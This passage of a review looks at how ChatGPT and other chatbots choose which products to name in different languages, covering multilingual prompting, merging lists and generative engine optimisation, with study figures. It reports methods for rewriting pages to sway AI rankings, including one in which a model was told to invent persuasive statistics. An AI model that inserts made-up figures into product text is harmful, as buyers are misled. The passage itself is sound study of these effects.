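Indirect evidence suggests that changing the search would matter. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, most of them about home internet in the United States. They then repeated the questions in a way that showed which pages each system retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, while page properties explained 2.8%. But 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page. An Estonian search might therefore add Merit Aktiva to the answer without removing FreshBooks, which the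 model can name from stored knowledge.

Developers could also make better use of the user's location. The English answers that Żatuchin collected in Tallinn named no Estonian product, even when they mentioned Estonia. The Russian answers named Merit Aktiva, SimplBooks and Xolo, so ChatGPT could evidently find or recall local names. A developer could instruct the model to look for domestic suppliers whenever national rules affect the choice, though Żatuchin did not test this. Such an instruction would sometimes mislead the model, for example when someone in Tallinn is choosing software for a company in Chicago. The chatbot could avoid that error by asking where the company pays tax, but this would add a step.

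Users can also add a few words naming the country. This brought more local items into English texts in the *MAKIEVAL* experiment, but the effect on lists of suppliers may be quite different.

### Asking in several languages

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, tested a method users can apply without a developer's help. They rewrote a question in several languages, added a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and combined the answers. The main test used English, Chinese and Japanese. They asked four models 105 questions, such as which writers are inspiring, and requested ten names in each language.

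An OpenAI model then labelled each person's likely nationality, ethnicity and region. For each of these, the researchers calculated the normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the names fall into one category and 1 if they spread as evenly as possible:

diversity = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / highest possible value

Here p(c) is the share of names in category c. The next table averages the scores for nationality, ethnicity and region. The basic multilingual method uses only the cue about the assistant's language, while the enhanced version adds a personal name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

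| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Three differently worded English questions | 0.315 | 0.311 |
| English, with a request for diversity | 0.370 | 0.341 |
| English, asking for further names twice | 0.378 | 0.359 |
| English, with basic cultural cues | 0.360 | 0.377 |
| Three languages, basic | 0.415 | 0.402 |
| Three languages, enhanced | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The basic multilingual method raised GPT-4o's nationality score from 0.335 to 0.465, roughly the difference between three and five equally common nationalities among 30 names. Much of the gain was also possible with English prompts. Asking GPT-4o for more names in English raised the average score to 0.378, and neither multilingual method did significantly better for this model. For each of the other three models, the basic multilingual method did significantly better than the best English alternative.

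Asking in Chinese also made the names more reliable. People recruited online searched for samples of 105 Chinese names and checked whether each belonged to someone in the right profession. With the basic cues, 87.6% of the names passed when the question was in Chinese and 73.3% when it was in English. With the enhanced cues, 92.3% and 81.0% passed. The checkers were in the United States and used Google and Wikipedia, so they may have rejected some real people who are little known outside China.

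Wang and colleagues report that changing the language without adding a cultural cue did not increase diversity in their preliminary tests. Żatuchin's questions had no such cue, yet the lists of accounting software changed almost completely with the language. This may be because a request for inspiring writers, unlike a choice of accounting software, doesn't depend on where the user lives. The models are also now old. On school mathematics problems, the multilingual method lowered accuracy by about 5% for two of the three models tested, but this is weak evidence about whether the added names are good recommendations.

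### Merging two lists

*The Language Blind Spot* notes that most tools for monitoring brands in AI answers use English. An auditor who adds a second language must choose a rule for combining the results, and that rule can remove the local names the second language added, as with ChatGPT's answers about accounting software in Tallinn.

| Product | Estonian answers | English answers | Average mention rate |
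|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Aktiva | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
| FreshBooks | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 50% |
| QuickBooks | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 50% |
| Wave | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 50% |
| SimplBooks | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42% |
| Directo | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42% |

Keeping only the products on both lists leaves none. Ranking the six by average mention rate and keeping the top four leaves one Estonian product and three global ones. Taking products from the two lists in turn gives two Estonian products and two global ones. An auditor should keep all six and report the counts for each language, because Merit Aktiva's average of 50% hides that it is missing in English.

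If only the three Estonian products handle Estonian tax rules well, every name on the Estonian list is useful to a buyer, but only half of those on the merged list are. The buyer can ask the chatbot which of the six support Estonian value-added tax and electronic invoices, then check the suppliers' sites. A buyer who already knows they need a local product could ask only in Estonian.

### Writing pages for chatbots

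Companies can try generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or altering web pages so that AI tools cite them or name the company more often. Sellers of GEO services often promise gains of "up to 40%". In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) traces the figure to an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 five web pages and added quotations to one of them. That page's share of the answer's text, weighted by position, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. The model already had the page, so the experiment did not test whether a search would find it.

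The chance of a citation is a product of three steps:

P(page cited) = P(chatbot searches) × P(search finds the page) × P(model cites a page it has found)

In the Swiss data of Schulte and colleagues, ChatGPT searched the web in only about 42% of runs. Suppose a search finds Arvela's page 2% of the time, and the model then cites it in 20% of those cases. The page would appear in 0.17% of answers. Better writing that raised the citation rate by 40%, from 20% to 28%, would bring this to 0.24%. If searches found the page 20% of the time and the citation rate stayed at 20%, it would appear in 1.7% of answers.

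In tests, rewriting a page has mostly done little to improve its place in chatbots' answers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as adding statistics or simplifying the language on six kinds of English text, from shop products to news. Only three of 54 combinations of method and text significantly improved a page's place in GPT-4o mini's answers, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For shop products, the best method raised a description by an average of 0.36 places, while putting it first in the model's input raised it by 2.77. Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. Martinez describes a test with a full search step, in which rewriting the main text reduced final citations by about 6%.

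Rewriting a page's text can strongly affect how newer systems rank it, though not consistently. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published six pages for each of 80 invented brands, one with the original product text and five with rewritten versions. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked them to rank the pages. The version written by CORE, a method that keeps revising a text in response to models' rankings, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, against 17% expected by chance. However, three of the researchers also developed CORE, and they had tuned its texts on ChatGPT's rankings. Claude, which read the texts directly, usually ranked CORE's version last. On ChatGPT, reversing the order of the links raised CORE's success rate from 74% to 94%. Because the researchers supplied the addresses, the test didn't measure whether the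 chatbots would find the pages themselves, the step at which an obscure firm is most likely to fail.

In the daily answers that Chen and Koudas collected, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages of the same website, the difference disappeared (−3.4%, not significant). Sites that chatbots cite often for other reasons also tend to use these blocks, which can make the popular advice to add one look better than it is. Pages whose titles or paragraphs closely matched users' questions did get more citations than other pages of the same site, but this pattern was weaker on companies' own sites.

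### English pages and coverage by others

A local firm can publish its own pages in English, but that may not be enough to get it named in English answers. According to Żatuchin, Estonian accounting firms already publish English documentation for e-Residency customers, yet his six English answers in Tallinn named none of them. This is weak evidence because it rests on six answers to one question. Documentation also explains how to use a product and rarely compares it with rivals, so it may not match a search for the best accounting software. Żatuchin proposes testing whether English content about a local supplier can bring it into English answers at all.

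Arvela could instead seek reviews and press coverage. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that independent publications supplied 92.1% of ChatGPT's sources on consumer electronics in the United States, compared with about 52% of Google's. They tell companies that translating their own pages is "not enough" without coverage in each local language. By the same reasoning, Arvela would need reviews in English for chatbots to name it in English answers. Martinez objects that the study is observational and does not show that new coverage causes recommendations, since a product that many people like will attract both.

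Small firms have the most to gain from coverage, because models know little about them. Chen and Koudas found in a second set of answers, about small business-software vendors, that a brand held a stable position only when the search found evidence about it. Martinez also cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but suggested them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* calls brands with little online presence the "hard, unsolved problem".

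Evidence that optimisation brings customers is even weaker. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners changed some pages, while visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.8, but a check of the method could not rule out chance.

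### Crowding, cost and false claims

If many companies optimise their pages, they compete for the same few places. In simulations by Puerto and colleagues, the average gain shrank towards zero as more sellers adopted a method. Firms would then have to keep paying to hold their position, and a small firm that couldn't pay might fall behind. Seeking coverage in several languages would multiply the cost.

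Optimisation can also help weaker competitors, at least at first. In the experiment behind the 40% figure, adding references more than doubled the lowest-ranked page's share and cut the top page's share by 30%. An Estonian firm that acted before its global rivals might benefit in the same way, if the search found its page.

Some methods work by adding false information. Using one such method, Kong and colleagues told a model to insert persuasive statistics and allowed it to make them up. All 80 resulting product descriptions contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Developers can filter out promotional text, but Martinez warns that a strict filter may also penalise small firms that describe their products honestly, and that a lenient one favours companies that can publish in bulk.
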